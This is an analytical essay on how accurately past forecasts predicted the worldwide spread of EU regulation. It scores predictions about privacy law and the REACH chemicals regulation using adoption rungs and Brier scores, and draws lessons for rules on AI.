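# How accurate past forecasts of the worldwide spread of regulation have been, and what they imply for AI rules

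## What it means for a rule to spread, and how to score a forecast that it will

Regulatory diffusion is the spread of a rule from one jurisdiction to others, caused at least partly by the first one's action. A government may copy a foreign statute, or a company may build its products to a foreign standard and sell the same products at home. In recent decades the European Union has been the best-known starting point. Its rules on personal data (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018), chemicals, carbon and, most recently, artificial intelligence (the AI Act of 2024) all prompted predictions that the rest of the world would follow, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check.

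Forecasts that a rule will spread need careful checking because the same words can describe different events. "The world will adopt European privacy rules" could mean that most countries will pass some privacy law, or that their laws will share the GDPR's distinctive features. It could also mean that officials in Brussels will accept those laws as equal to their own, or that a web company will give a user in Ohio the same rights as a user in Lyon. Some of these events are much rarer than others, and a forecaster who meant one can easily get credit for another.

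### Bradford's theory and its conditions

The standard account comes from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia Law School. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can make its rules global without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. The name is modeled on the older term "California Effect", which describes how California's large market and strict standards could set the rules for other American states. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the 2020 book that followed, Bradford (2021) set out five conditions that must all hold at once for the Brussels Effect to occur.

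The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market. Its influence on an exporter depends on how much that exporter sells there compared with elsewhere, so the EU's influence differs by industry. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) describes an EU directive on scrapped vehicles that had little effect on American carmakers, because they sold virtually no cars in Europe. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had a strong European business, adjusted to it. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms or shut them out of the market. Finally, it needs the political will to make its rules strict, because a product that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy laxer ones too.

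The other two conditions concern the thing regulated. First, it must be inelastic, meaning it cannot move away. Shoppers stay in Europe whatever the rules on shampoo, but capital can go to another financial centre. Bradford therefore expects consumer rules to spread and financial rules mostly not to. Second, the firm's production or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning the firm cannot keep one standard for Europe and another for everyone else at reasonable cost.

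Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. When the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended even though the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Genetically modified crops are a less clear case. A farmer could in principle grow one variety for Europe and another for home, but would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping, and some American farmers plant only EU-approved varieties instead. Film distributors could divide their market by selling DVDs with a different region code for each part of the world. Labour rules are just as easy to divide. A firm can give long holidays in France and short ones elsewhere, so the EU's labour rules secure compliance only inside Europe.

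Bradford regards non-divisibility as the condition that explains the most. Where all five conditions hold, she predicts that the stricter regulator will prevail, even if another great power disagrees. The claim is bold and therefore useful to test, but every condition is a matter of degree and none has a threshold. Two careful people can disagree beforehand about whether a product is divisible, and afterwards it is tempting to infer the answer from whether the rule spread.

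Bradford's original theory of the Brussels Effect concerns market forces. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for any spread of regulation from the EU, whatever drives it. The wider sense is better for judging forecasts, because a prediction that other countries will copy a law can come true by any mechanism.

### The company's choice

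De facto diffusion happens when companies follow the rule in places where no law requires it. Whether they do so comes down to a calculation. A multinational facing a new EU rule can leave the EU market, sell one compliant product everywhere, or differentiate, which means selling a compliant version in the EU and another version elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung set out the terms of the comparison, and a condensed version needs four quantities:

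- E is the profit from EU sales, after all the costs of complying there.
- A is the profit outside the EU if the firm sells the compliant version there.
- B is the profit outside the EU if the firm sells a non-compliant version there, after the cost of meeting local rules.
- D is the cost of keeping two versions: duplicate development, duplicate paperwork, and working out which customer should get which.

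Leaving the EU earns B. One product everywhere earns E + A. Differentiation earns E + B − D. One product everywhere is therefore the most profitable choice when

B − A < D and B − A < E.

The firm follows the EU rule worldwide if the amount it would lose by selling the compliant version outside Europe (B − A) is less than both the cost of running two versions and the value of the European market. The one-off cost of becoming compliant appears only in E. A firm that stays in Europe has already paid it, so that cost does not count against selling the same product elsewhere.

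An invented firm has E = 30, A = 92, B = 100 and D = 12, in millions of euros. Leaving earns it 100, differentiating earns 118, and selling one product everywhere earns 122. If the firm then finds a way to switch the European features on and off in software, D falls to 3 and differentiating earns 127. The EU rule now stays in Europe, even though neither the rule nor the size of the market has changed.

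D depends largely on how early in development the two versions must split (Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking"). If a rule governs the data used to train an AI system, two versions may require two training runs. If it just requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, the company can show the notice only to European users. D was low for Tesla when it cut back its driver-assistance functions in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. D is lower still when a firm already runs separate versions, perhaps because some countries require local data storage.

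The gap between B and A varies too. It shrinks when foreign customers see compliance as a mark of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's CE safety mark. It grows when each additional customer adds to the cost of compliance, as happens with human moderators or overseers but not with a rewritten manual.

Companies make this decision separately for each requirement, so the forecast "companies will apply the law worldwide" combines many separate predictions. Their decisions can also change after the forecast has apparently come true, since Bradford herself notes that firms have a reason to develop technology that makes their products easier to divide between markets.

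### Four routes into other countries' law

De jure diffusion happens when other governments pass laws modelled on the original rule. De facto diffusion can happen without it. Bradford stresses that much global business follows EU rules while other states leave their laws unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish four routes by which governments copy a rule.

The simplest way for an EU rule to spread is as a blueprint, when a government that wants roughly what the EU wants adopts its text, either after seeing it work or, quite often, before anyone knows whether it does. Bradford adds that this is practical because EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with a small civil service can in effect outsource the drafting.

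A second way rules spread is through international bodies and negotiations. The EU promotes its approach in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where its centralised system for setting product standards has given it an advantage over the United States, whose system is more scattered. Countries that then adopt the ISO standard may be following the EU's approach without consulting EU law.

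Lobbying is the route most closely tied to Bradford's market theory. Exporters that already meet the EU rule bear a cost that their domestic rivals escape, so they press their own government to impose the rule on everyone. The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that this happens. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear reported case for an EU rule. Supporters of an EU scheme for auditing companies' environmental management helped to bring about ISO 14001 in 1996, but that is a voluntary international standard, not a foreign law. The chief executives of Alphabet and Apple have called for American privacy legislation since the GDPR, but publicly calling for a law is not the same as lobbying for it or getting it passed.

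The last route is a condition on market access, in which the EU makes trade easier for countries whose rules match its own. The clearest example is the adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards, as they can within the EU. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the EU countries approve it, and the Commission adopts it. Japan strengthened its privacy rules and then received a decision in 2019.

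The test is demanding because the foreign system must give protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Kanstinger explains in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*. The Commission adopted its decision for Brazil on 26 January 2026, more than five years after Brazil's GDPR-inspired law took effect. A country can also lose the status. The Commission must review its decisions periodically, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

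### A ladder of adoption

"Adopted the EU's rule" covers everything from a vague statute to a working regime with inspectors and fines. Four rungs separate the cases.

| Rung | What has happened | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any law | The country has passed a law on the subject | Count statutes |
| 2. Distinctive features | The law contains elements particular to the original | Score the text against a fixed list |
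| 3. Judged equivalent | A competent body has found that the law matches the original | Look for a formal decision |
| 4. In force and enforced | The law applies, and someone makes people obey it | Look for a regulator, cases and penalties |

Privacy law shows how much the number of countries can differ between rungs. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries with such a law by March 2025. Excluding the EU's 27 members leaves about 145 on rung 1. At that date the European Commission recognised 15 countries and territories as providing adequate data protection, including Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Andorra and the Faroe Islands. It has since added Brazil, bringing the total to 16.

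Suppose someone had predicted in 2015 that "more than 100 countries outside the EU will have European-style privacy law by March 2025". The forecast was right by a wide margin if read as a claim about rung 1, but wrong by a factor of almost seven if read as a claim about rung 3, and its wording doesn't settle which reading is fair.

Rung 2 lies between them and takes the most work to measure. The usual method is to list features that appear in the EU law but not in earlier international models, then count how many appear in each foreign statute. The result depends a good deal on the choice of list. An essay published by E-International Relations scored 58 non-EU privacy laws and bills from 2016 to 2020 on 11 such features and found that on average 84% were present. But ten of the 11 came from a list that Greenleaf had drawn up for the EU's 1995 privacy directive, so a high score shows closeness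 to the European tradition but cannot show that a country copied the GDPR in particular.

On rung 3, a country without an adequacy decision has not necessarily failed the test, because the Commission may never have examined that country's law. The rungs also do not always come in order. The United States obtained a decision in 2023, limited to companies that join a special framework, while it had no general federal privacy law. Many rules also have no official judge of equivalence. The 2021 draft of the AI Act contained nothing like the adequacy procedure, so a forecast about equivalence in AI law has to name another test, such as a mutual recognition agreement.

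Rung 4 matters because even the original rule can go largely unused. The EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products served as a model for more than a dozen countries. According to an official evaluation that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, injured people across the EU brought at least 798 claims under it to court between 2000 and 2016, fewer than 50 a year. The true number is probably higher, since many disputes settle out of court, but copying the text did not necessarily give a country much of a deterrent.

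### Scoring the forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. For the spread of a law, the criterion has to name the countries, the rung and the source of the count. The choice of source can change the result. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' directory, *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, counts 137 countries with national privacy laws, and a later tally by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, counts 144. A prediction of "150 countries" would be false on the association's figures but true on Greenleaf's count of 172.

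The forecast also needs a deadline, because without one "countries will follow" can never be proved wrong. If 50 countries lack a certain law and five of them pass it in a typical year, the base rate (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases) is 10% a year for each country. If that rate holds steady, a given country has a 41% chance of passing the law within five years (1 − 0.9⁵) and a 65% chance within ten, so it is right to say the country will "probably" pass the law within ten years, but not within five.

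A base rate comes from a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable, and there is usually more than one to choose from. Greenleaf's figures show that an average of 3.3 new countries a year have adopted a law since 1973, but 5.4 a year since 2020. A forecaster could defend starting from either rate, and the two lead to different forecasts.

When a forecaster gives probabilities, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For each event, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

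Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p the probability given and o the outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates, for each of five countries, the chance that it will pass a law with the original's distinctive features (rung 2) within five years. Two of the five pass such a law in that time.

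| Country | Probability given | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.212 |

This forecaster ranked the countries in exactly the right order, but the probabilities were all too high. The score was therefore only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would have got by knowing only the 30% base rate and forecasting it for every country. With the same order and lower probabilities (0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), the score would have been 0.092.

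A forecaster who gave all five countries a 95% chance would have scored 0.54, worse than guessing. If the question had been about rung 1, and all five countries had passed a law of some kind, the same forecasts would have scored 0.0025, close to perfect. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which rung the question was about. Five forecasts are also too few to tell skill from luck, especially when neighbouring countries copy one another, because their outcomes are then not independent.

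Forecasts in this field often come without numbers. Siegmann and Anderljung, for example, called diffusion "likely" for parts of the EU's AI rules, without giving a percentage or a date. Such a forecast cannot have a Brier score, but one can still check, rung by rung, whether what it describes has happened.

Some statements that look like forecasts express ambitions. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved the AI Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard" (quoted in Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). The Council had spent years on the law and had good reason to promote it. Because "can" is compatible with every outcome, the statement should not be scored as a success or a failure, whether or not anyone copies the Act. It is still some evidence that the Act will spread, because a government that wants its rule adopted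 elsewhere will commit officials and money to promoting it, and a forecaster should take that effort into account.

### Whether the EU was the cause

A forecast that a rule will spread includes the claim that other governments will adopt similar rules and the claim that the original rule will help cause them to. The first can be true without the second, since two governments facing the same problem may independently choose the same solution. Siegmann and Anderljung think this is especially likely for AI, where many countries met the same new problems at about the same time.

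Similar laws may also have a common source. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg body that is separate from the EU and has more member countries, opened a binding data protection treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. The treaty helped to inspire the EU's first privacy directive 14 years later, and some scholars therefore speak of a "Strasbourg Effect". The model may also come from outside Europe. California passed a law in 2018 requiring certain bots to disclose that they are bots, so a country that now requires this of chatbots may have taken the idea from California.

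Timing helps only somewhat to sort these cases. A law that came before the EU's final text may still owe something to it, because drafts circulate for years and foreign officials read them. Shared oddities of drafting are better evidence than shared general principles, because they are hard to explain by coincidence. A traceable link is the best evidence. A former Chinese vice-minister of commerce, Ma Xiuhong, said publicly that China had borrowed from European competition law in writing its own. The rapporteur of an AI bill in Brazil's lower house named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration, but the bill took a noticeably different approach from the EU's, so even an acknowledged influence may have little effect on the text.

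For a foreign law to count as diffusion, the EU's action must be part of the explanation, but it need not be the only cause. The test is whether the law would have come later, or looked different, had the EU done nothing. That question has no clear answer under the account Crum proposes, "experimentalist governance", a theory taken from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In it, regulators who are all unsure what works, including the EU's, watch one another and borrow selectively, so laws may grow alike without any one jurisdiction having set the standard.

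## 1995 to 2015: forecasts that data privacy laws would become universal

The German state of Hesse passed the first data privacy law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. By the end of the 1980s some 20 countries had one, according to the count in *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020). In 1995 the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, and gave its member states until October 1998 to bring their laws up to a common standard. Article 25 of the Directive barred the transfer of personal data to any country outside the EU that did not ensure "an adequate level of protection", with exceptions such as clear consent or the performance of a contract. Today's adequacy decisions descend from that article, and most forecasts of the Directive's influence abroad started from it.

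### What observers expected of the Directive

Colin Bennett, a Canadian political scientist, gave one of the earliest assessments to a government workshop in August 1995. In *The European Union Data Protection Directive*, Bennett (1995) stressed that the Directive's main purpose was to harmonise European law, not to raise standards in other countries. He still expected Europeans to take the rule on data transfers abroad seriously, because their own companies would resent foreign competitors who escaped it. The final text required only "adequate" protection, rather than the "equivalent" protection required in earlier drafts. Nobody could define "adequate", so Bennett predicted that decisions would be "unpredictable and politicized". He thought embarrassment might move Canada more than lost trade would, since Spain and Greece, dictatorships within living memory, had or would soon have better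 privacy standards. He suspected that, in the long run, only a statute would spare Canada repeated case-by-case disputes over adequacy.

Canada passed such a statute in 2000, and the European Commission recognised it in December 2001, so the forecast was a good one. However, *Privacy Protection in a Global Context* (Bygrave 2004) describes how the law incorporates a code that the Canadian Standards Association based on 1980 guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. European pressure may help explain why Canada legislated when it did, but it explains much less of the law's content.

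In *The Adequacy of Privacy* (1997), Bennett and Raab called the Directive a model for countries without data protection laws. They judged that neither Canada nor the United States could claim adequate protection, but that Canada was moving towards a comprehensive policy.

The United States was the hard case for these forecasts because it had strict rules for some industries but no general privacy law. Peter Swire, a law professor, and Robert Litan, an economist, interviewed more than a hundred officials, business people and other specialists on both sides of the Atlantic. In *None of Your Business* (1998), they described the EU and the United States, which traded over $500 billion a year, as on a "collision course". Their policy brief of February 1998, *Avoiding a Showdown Over EU Privacy Laws*, made projections specific enough to score, which was unusual for the period.

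| Projection, February 1998 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The EU was unlikely to declare American privacy protection inadequate across the board | Correct |
| It would judge adequacy by sector and practice, and would probably approve industries with their own privacy statutes, such as credit reporting | Mostly wrong: in 2000 it approved a single voluntary scheme for companies in many industries |
| Unless the two sides soon found a general compromise, it would very likely single out some American companies or sectors | Probably wrong: the compromise took until July 2000, and the Commission made no finding against an American industry in the meantime |
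| Congress would not pass a comprehensive privacy law by October 1998 | Correct, and it still had not done so by 2026 |

Under a compromise called Safe Harbor, American companies could receive European data if they publicly agreed to follow principles loosely based on the Directive. The Commission accepted that promise as adequate protection, and more than 500 companies had joined by mid-2004. This outcome was closer to what Swire and Litan had recommended than to what they had forecast. They had proposed industry codes, encouraged by the Department of Commerce, with the Federal Trade Commission free to prosecute firms that broke their commitments.

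Safe Harbor also changed what people could reasonably expect of the Directive. Observers had feared a trade war if the United States did not change its approach to privacy. The scheme avoided one without a new federal statute, and presumably removed much of the pressure on Congress to pass one. American companies were treated more gently than some countries that had passed privacy laws. Australia extended its privacy act to private business in 2000, but by 2004 the Commission had not recognised it. The Australian law did have gaps, including an exemption for most firms with a turnover of A$3 million or less. Even so, "politicized" looks like a fair prediction.

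The EU's Court of Justice struck down two American arrangements, Safe Harbor and then, in 2020, its successor. After the second ruling, Swire returned to the 1998 book in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *After Schrems II and the EDPB Guidance, Lessons from a 1998 Study*, because a rule that in effect kept European data in Europe had become more likely again.

Shaffer's *Globalization and Social Protection* (2000) is the best source of evidence that the EU caused the American response. Many member states could already ban transfers to countries with weak privacy protection, yet American officials drafted the Safe Harbor principles only once the threat came from the EU as a whole. Shaffer expected European market power to push American standards upward but left open how far companies would go. He also noted that American firms, large and small, opposed further privacy legislation, which counts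 against the idea that exporters who meet a European rule will lobby for it at home. European practice was not clearly ahead of American practice either. Bygrave cites a survey from 2000 in which EU-based shopping sites had privacy policies no better than American ones, and some of the American policies were the best in the sample.

Other scholars made larger claims. Heisenberg and Fandel (2002), in *Projecting EU Regimes Abroad*, said that the Directive had already become the de facto international privacy regime. Birnhack (2008), in *The EU Data Protection Directive*, called it the "main engine" of an emerging global regime. Bygrave, however, thought in 2004 that major progress towards harmonised privacy law worldwide was extremely unlikely in the short term, and he questioned whether the EU could bring other countries' laws into line with its own. The Asia-Pacific economies were drafting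 a rival set of principles, and the transfer rule was barely working, since the Commission itself had found that a substantial amount of data left Europe without any regulation. He feared that enforcing the rule properly might create so much paperwork that the system would collapse.

Bygrave was right about formal equivalence. Leaving Safe Harbor aside, by 2015 the Commission had recognised only 11 countries and territories as adequate, several of them tiny. Birnhack's claim is more accurate when judged by the content of laws. Chander and Schwartz, in *Privacy and/or Trade*, found that more than 60 countries outside the EU now assess whether another country's privacy laws are adequate before letting personal data be sent there. This test was the Directive's most distinctive device, though some of these countries copied it only after it had become part of the GDPR.

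Observers also disagreed about whether Europe was coercing other countries into adopting privacy laws. Shaffer quotes Bennett's 1997 prediction of "a more coercive effect on countries outside", whereas Birnhack described soft influence without coercion. The patchy enforcement supports Birnhack's view, as few governments can have passed laws in response to Europe actually cutting off their data. Fear of losing data may have mattered more, but it could take many years to produce a law. Bygrave mentions reports from 2003 that India was considering a law modelled on the Directive to protect its outsourcing industry, but India did not pass a general data protection law until 2023.

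### Greenleaf's forecast of 2013

None of these writers said how many countries would have privacy laws by a given date. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who began counting such laws in 2011, came much closer. In *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* (2013), he counted 99 countries with a law in mid-2013, considerably more than earlier commentators had assumed. Kazakhstan and South Africa brought the total to 101 by September, hence the title. He thought it likely that such laws would be "ubiquitous" "within a decade", by which he meant that they would exist in "almost all economically more significant countries, and most others".

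He counts a law as a data privacy law if it is comprehensive and meets minimum formal standards drawn largely from two early international texts, the OECD's guidelines and the Council of Europe's Convention 108. Most such laws cover both business and government, but a law that covers only one can qualify. He also counts separate legal jurisdictions, such as self-governing territories, as countries. A law can count even if nobody enforces it, because the test concerns what the statute contains.

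These choices affect the total. In *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*, Swift (2023) notes that Greenleaf leaves the United States off his list of countries without a law because it has statutes such as the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies. David Banisar, who keeps a separate count, includes the United States among the countries without a law. He told MLex, in *Eager to share in global digital economy, developing nations embrace data protection*, that about 80 UN members still had no law.

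Greenleaf gave two reasons for his forecast. The number of laws was growing at an accelerating rate, and at least 20 more countries had official bills before their legislatures or under government consideration. The forecast depended on the acceleration continuing, because enacting 20 of those bills would by itself have brought the total to only about 120.

### What the later counts show

Greenleaf has updated the count about every two years. The table draws on *Global Data Privacy Laws 2017*, *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019*, *Now 157 Countries* (2022), Swift's report of the 2023 edition and *Global data privacy laws 2025*. The yearly rates come from simple division.

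| Date | Countries with a law | Added since the row above | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 99 | | |
| Early 2015 | 109 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Early 2017 | 120 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Early 2019 | 132 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Early 2021 | 145 | 13 | 6.5 |
| March 2022 | 157 | 12 | 10 |
| March 2023 | 162 | 5 | 5 |
| March 2025 | 172 | 10 | 5 |

The forecast's deadline was mid-2023, so the March 2023 count of 162 is the one to use. The "most others" part of the forecast had clearly come true. Swift reports that 36 UN members then had neither a law nor a bill and that at least 20 more countries had only bills. That leaves roughly 137 of the 193 members with a law, or 71%. The UN's trade and development body, using slightly different definitions, also counted 137.

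Greenleaf's forecast about "almost all economically more significant countries" is harder to score because he did not list them. The 19 countries that then belonged to the G20 are a reasonable stand-in. By mid-2023, 17 of them had passed a general privacy law that covered business. The exceptions were the United States and India, and India passed its law that August. Greenleaf was therefore right, or very nearly right, on a test stricter than his own.

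Calling data privacy laws "ubiquitous" without qualification would overstate their spread. The UN body found them in only 48% of the least developed countries, and no Pacific island state in Greenleaf's survey had one. In 2023 Greenleaf wrote both that ubiquity "has now been reached", counting countries with bills, and that laws would become ubiquitous "probably within this decade".

It was also a harder forecast to get right than it looks now. From 1973 to 2013, countries adopted laws at an average of about 2.5 a year (99 over 40 years). Someone who extended that average for another decade would have predicted

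99 + (10 × 2.5) ≈ 124 countries by 2023,

which is 38 too few. At that level, little more than half of UN members would have had a law, and whether that amounted to "most others" would have been open to argument. Extending the acceleration at full strength would have failed in the other direction. Greenleaf and Cottier's figures imply running totals of 10, 20, 40 and 80 at the end of each decade from the 1970s to the 2000s, a doubling every ten years. Another doubling from 99 gives 198. The real figure fell almost exactly halfway between the two, so Greenleaf was right to expect more than the long-run average, and he was wise not to commit himself to a curve.

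Since 2020, an average of 5.4 countries a year have passed their first data privacy law, down from 6.2 a year in the 2010s, when 62 countries did so. Some slowing is expected as fewer countries remain without a law. Greenleaf describes the recent rate as a rise because he compares it with the long-run average of 3.3 a year, which includes the slow early decades. Greenleaf's 2025 survey was the first to conclude that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

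Some of the measured growth also comes from Greenleaf discovering older laws. Greenleaf and Cottier describe the ten laws they added during 2019 as "enacted or located", meaning that some of them already existed. The early counts missed laws too. Greenleaf found 76 countries with laws in 2011, yet the later list has 80 by the end of 2009. Discovery therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent surge between 2011 and 2013, which must have made the acceleration look steeper. It would also explain a small mismatch in the recent figures. Growth from 142 countries at the end of 2019 to 172 in March 2025 is 5.8 a year, not 5.4, a difference of about two laws over the period. This does not affect the verdict on the 2013 forecast, which depends on how many countries had laws in 2023, not on when they passed them.

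In 2020, Greenleaf and Cottier made a new forecast that more than 200 countries and territories would have data privacy laws by the end of the decade if the trajectory continued. If 5.4 a year adopted such laws, the total would reach about 198. Greenleaf (2025) counted the Gambia as number 173 in September 2025, although the bill its parliament had passed still needed the president's assent. The forecast looks slightly more likely to miss than to come true.

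### Brussels or Strasbourg?

The total doubled in the 1980s, before the Directive, and again in each of the next two decades. Because the growth rate did not visibly change after 1995, the count does not show that the EU caused the spread. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty, was arguably the real source. Papakonstantinou (2024), in *Data privacy law as a new field of law*, treats the Convention and the OECD guidelines, which preceded it by four months, as joint milestones. The two contain similar principles, and the privacy acts of Australia (1988) and New Zealand (1993) both refer to the OECD text in their preambles. If these earlier texts were the source, the EU mostly passed on principles that other bodies had already written.

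Bygrave (2021), in *The 'Strasbourg Effect' on data protection in light of the 'Brussels Effect'*, uses "Strasbourg Effect" in discussing how far the modernised Convention might influence countries outside Europe in future. Greenleaf hoped for such influence in 2017, when he called the Convention the only viable global privacy treaty.

The reply to the objection depends on what the Directive added. In 2001 the Council of Europe supplemented its Convention with a protocol on data transfers and supervisory authorities, and Bygrave found in 2004 that these rules essentially duplicated the Directive's. On those points, the Directive influenced the Convention. The Convention had been open to countries outside the Council of Europe from the start, but none had ratified it by 2004. Argentina, meanwhile, modelled its 2000 law on the Directive and on Spanish legislation, and received an EU adequacy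 decision in 2003. In Eastern Europe, countries preparing to join the EU had to adopt the Directive's rules whether or not they agreed with them.

The reply works for those features but not for the basic principles. Rights to see and correct one's own data, and limits on what an organisation may collect, existed well before 1995, so the EU may have had little influence on a country that adopted them later. Even restrictions on transfers existed in several European national laws before the Directive gave them a common form. Greenleaf's definition would count a statute copied entirely from the OECD guidelines, so his forecast could have come true even if the Directive had had no influence abroad. The forecast's success is good evidence that privacy laws spread quickly, but evidence for a Brussels Effect has to come from the texts of the laws.

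## 2003 to 2016: forecasts for chemicals, electronics and carbon rules

It is easier to show that a country copied the EU's chemicals law than its privacy law, because many of the privacy law's principles came from elsewhere. *Jumping the Pond* (Sachs, 2009) describes REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on industrial chemicals, as the first major regime to move the burden of proving safety from governments to manufacturers. A foreign law that does the same, with the same tonnage thresholds, was very probably influenced by REACH.

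### How REACH works

Earlier European law required companies to test a new substance once they made 10 kg of it, but exempted the 100,106 substances already on the market in 1981. Officials who suspected that an older substance was dangerous had to prove it themselves. EUbusiness' *REACH EU chemicals policy* (2006), a reprint of the European Commission's questions and answers, shows how slow this was. Since 1993 the authorities had chosen 140 high-volume substances for assessment and had finished reports on about 70.

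REACH stands for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, and it covers both old and new substances. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency by submitting a dossier on its properties, its uses and how to handle it safely. Above 10 tonnes the company must add a chemical safety report, and the testing requirements grow again at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that does not register a substance cannot sell it, a principle usually shortened to "no data, no market". The deadlines for substances already on sale were 2010 for those above 1,000 tonnes (and for some of the most hazardous at lower volumes), 2013 for those above 100 tonnes and 2018 for the rest.

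During evaluation, regulators check dossiers and can reject a thin one or order more tests. Authorisation covers "substances of very high concern", such as carcinogens and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue. Once such a substance is on the authorisation list, companies may not use it after a "sunset date" without permission for that use. Depending on the substance, they must show either that they can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh it and no safer alternative exists. Restriction is a simpler tool that bans or limits a substance for everyone.

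The Commission's forecasts for REACH inside Europe were too high. It expected companies to register about 30,000 substances, but they had registered roughly 21,500 by the 2018 deadline. It also expected around 1,500 substances to be classed as being of very high concern within 11 years. Almost two decades later, the candidate list had about 250 entries (some of them groups of chemicals), and fewer than 60 had moved to the authorisation list. A country that copied REACH exactly would therefore have ended up with a milder law in practice than people had in mind in 2006.

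### "People will follow ours"

When the European Parliament approved REACH in December 2006, Günter Verheugen, the commissioner for industry, said, "We are setting standards worldwide. People will follow ours." The quotation comes from *Europe chemical laws will be adopted globally* (2007), a reposted Financial Times report in which industry representatives also said Asian countries were already considering similar rules.

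The Commission's written answer was more careful. It said that REACH had "the potential to inspire new standards worldwide" and that seven countries had shown a keen interest in learning from it: Switzerland, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and China. South Korea now has a close copy. Norway applies REACH itself, because it belongs to the European Economic Area and has to adopt most of the EU's single-market law. Switzerland aligned its chemicals ordinance with REACH in 2009 but required registration only for new substances (Banerjee, 2010, *Reach-like regulations enacted globally*). Canada, Japan and China strengthened systems that lack REACH's central duty, and New Zealand kept its own law of 1996. Of the seven countries the Commission picked as promising, only South Korea freely chose to adopt a close copy.

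Legal scholars concentrated on the United States. Sachs, an American law professor, wrote that REACH "significantly increases the likelihood" of American reform, but that reform was not inevitable and the country was unlikely to adopt every component of REACH. He was more confident about the market, predicting that toxicity data published in Europe would reach American buyers, campaigners, lawyers and state regulators, and that European norms would increasingly govern the American chemicals trade whatever Congress did. Joanne Scott's *From Brussels with Love*, also from 2009, traced REACH's influence on individual American states.

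The broadest statement came from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, in a 2011 post. In *Ripples of REACH*, Tracy and Denison wrote that "more and more of the globe" was coming under "REACH-like policies", with the United States as the notable exception. They based this on Japan, Turkey and South Korea, whose policies were only loosely "REACH-like". The Korean law was then a draft, the Turkish one was an inventory for which companies had to supply only data they could find with reasonable effort, and the Japanese one was an amendment to a 1973 statute.

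The expectations of Banerjee, a manager at the European chemical industry's trade association, are easier to check. She reported that Turkey planned to adopt REACH in 2013, but it did so in 2017. She thought the reform bills then before the US Congress were unlikely to pass in that session, and they did not. Her survey of seven non-EU countries and territories left out South Korea, which passed the most complete copy of REACH three years later.

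### Copies and borrowings

REACH's central requirement is that companies supply hazard data on both old and new substances before selling them. In the table, a law is a copy if it has this requirement and a borrowing if it has only some of REACH's other parts.

| Jurisdiction | Law | Main threshold (per company per year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Act of 2013, in force 2015, widened in 2019 | 1 tonne | Close copy, with deadlines running to 2030 |
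| Turkey | Regulation of 2017 | 1 tonne | Close copy, with the 2023 deadline moved to 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| United Kingdom | EU text kept in domestic law from 2021 | 1 tonne | Inherited copy, with registration repeatedly postponed |
| Taiwan | Rules of 2014, revised in 2019 | 0.1 tonne for basic information | Partial copy, with full data for 106 older substances |
| China | Orders of 2010 and 2020 | 10 tonnes for full registration | Borrowed parts, for new substances only |
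| Japan | Act of 1973, amended in 2009 | 1 tonne for annual reports | Borrowed parts, with the state assessing the risk |
| India | Draft rules of 2020 | 1 tonne in the draft | No law in force by the end of 2025 |
| United States | Act of 1976, amended in 2016 | None for existing substances | Its own model |

The table omits rung 3 of the ladder, a formal finding of equivalence, because REACH has no such procedure. A Korean company that has registered a substance in South Korea must still register it in the EU.

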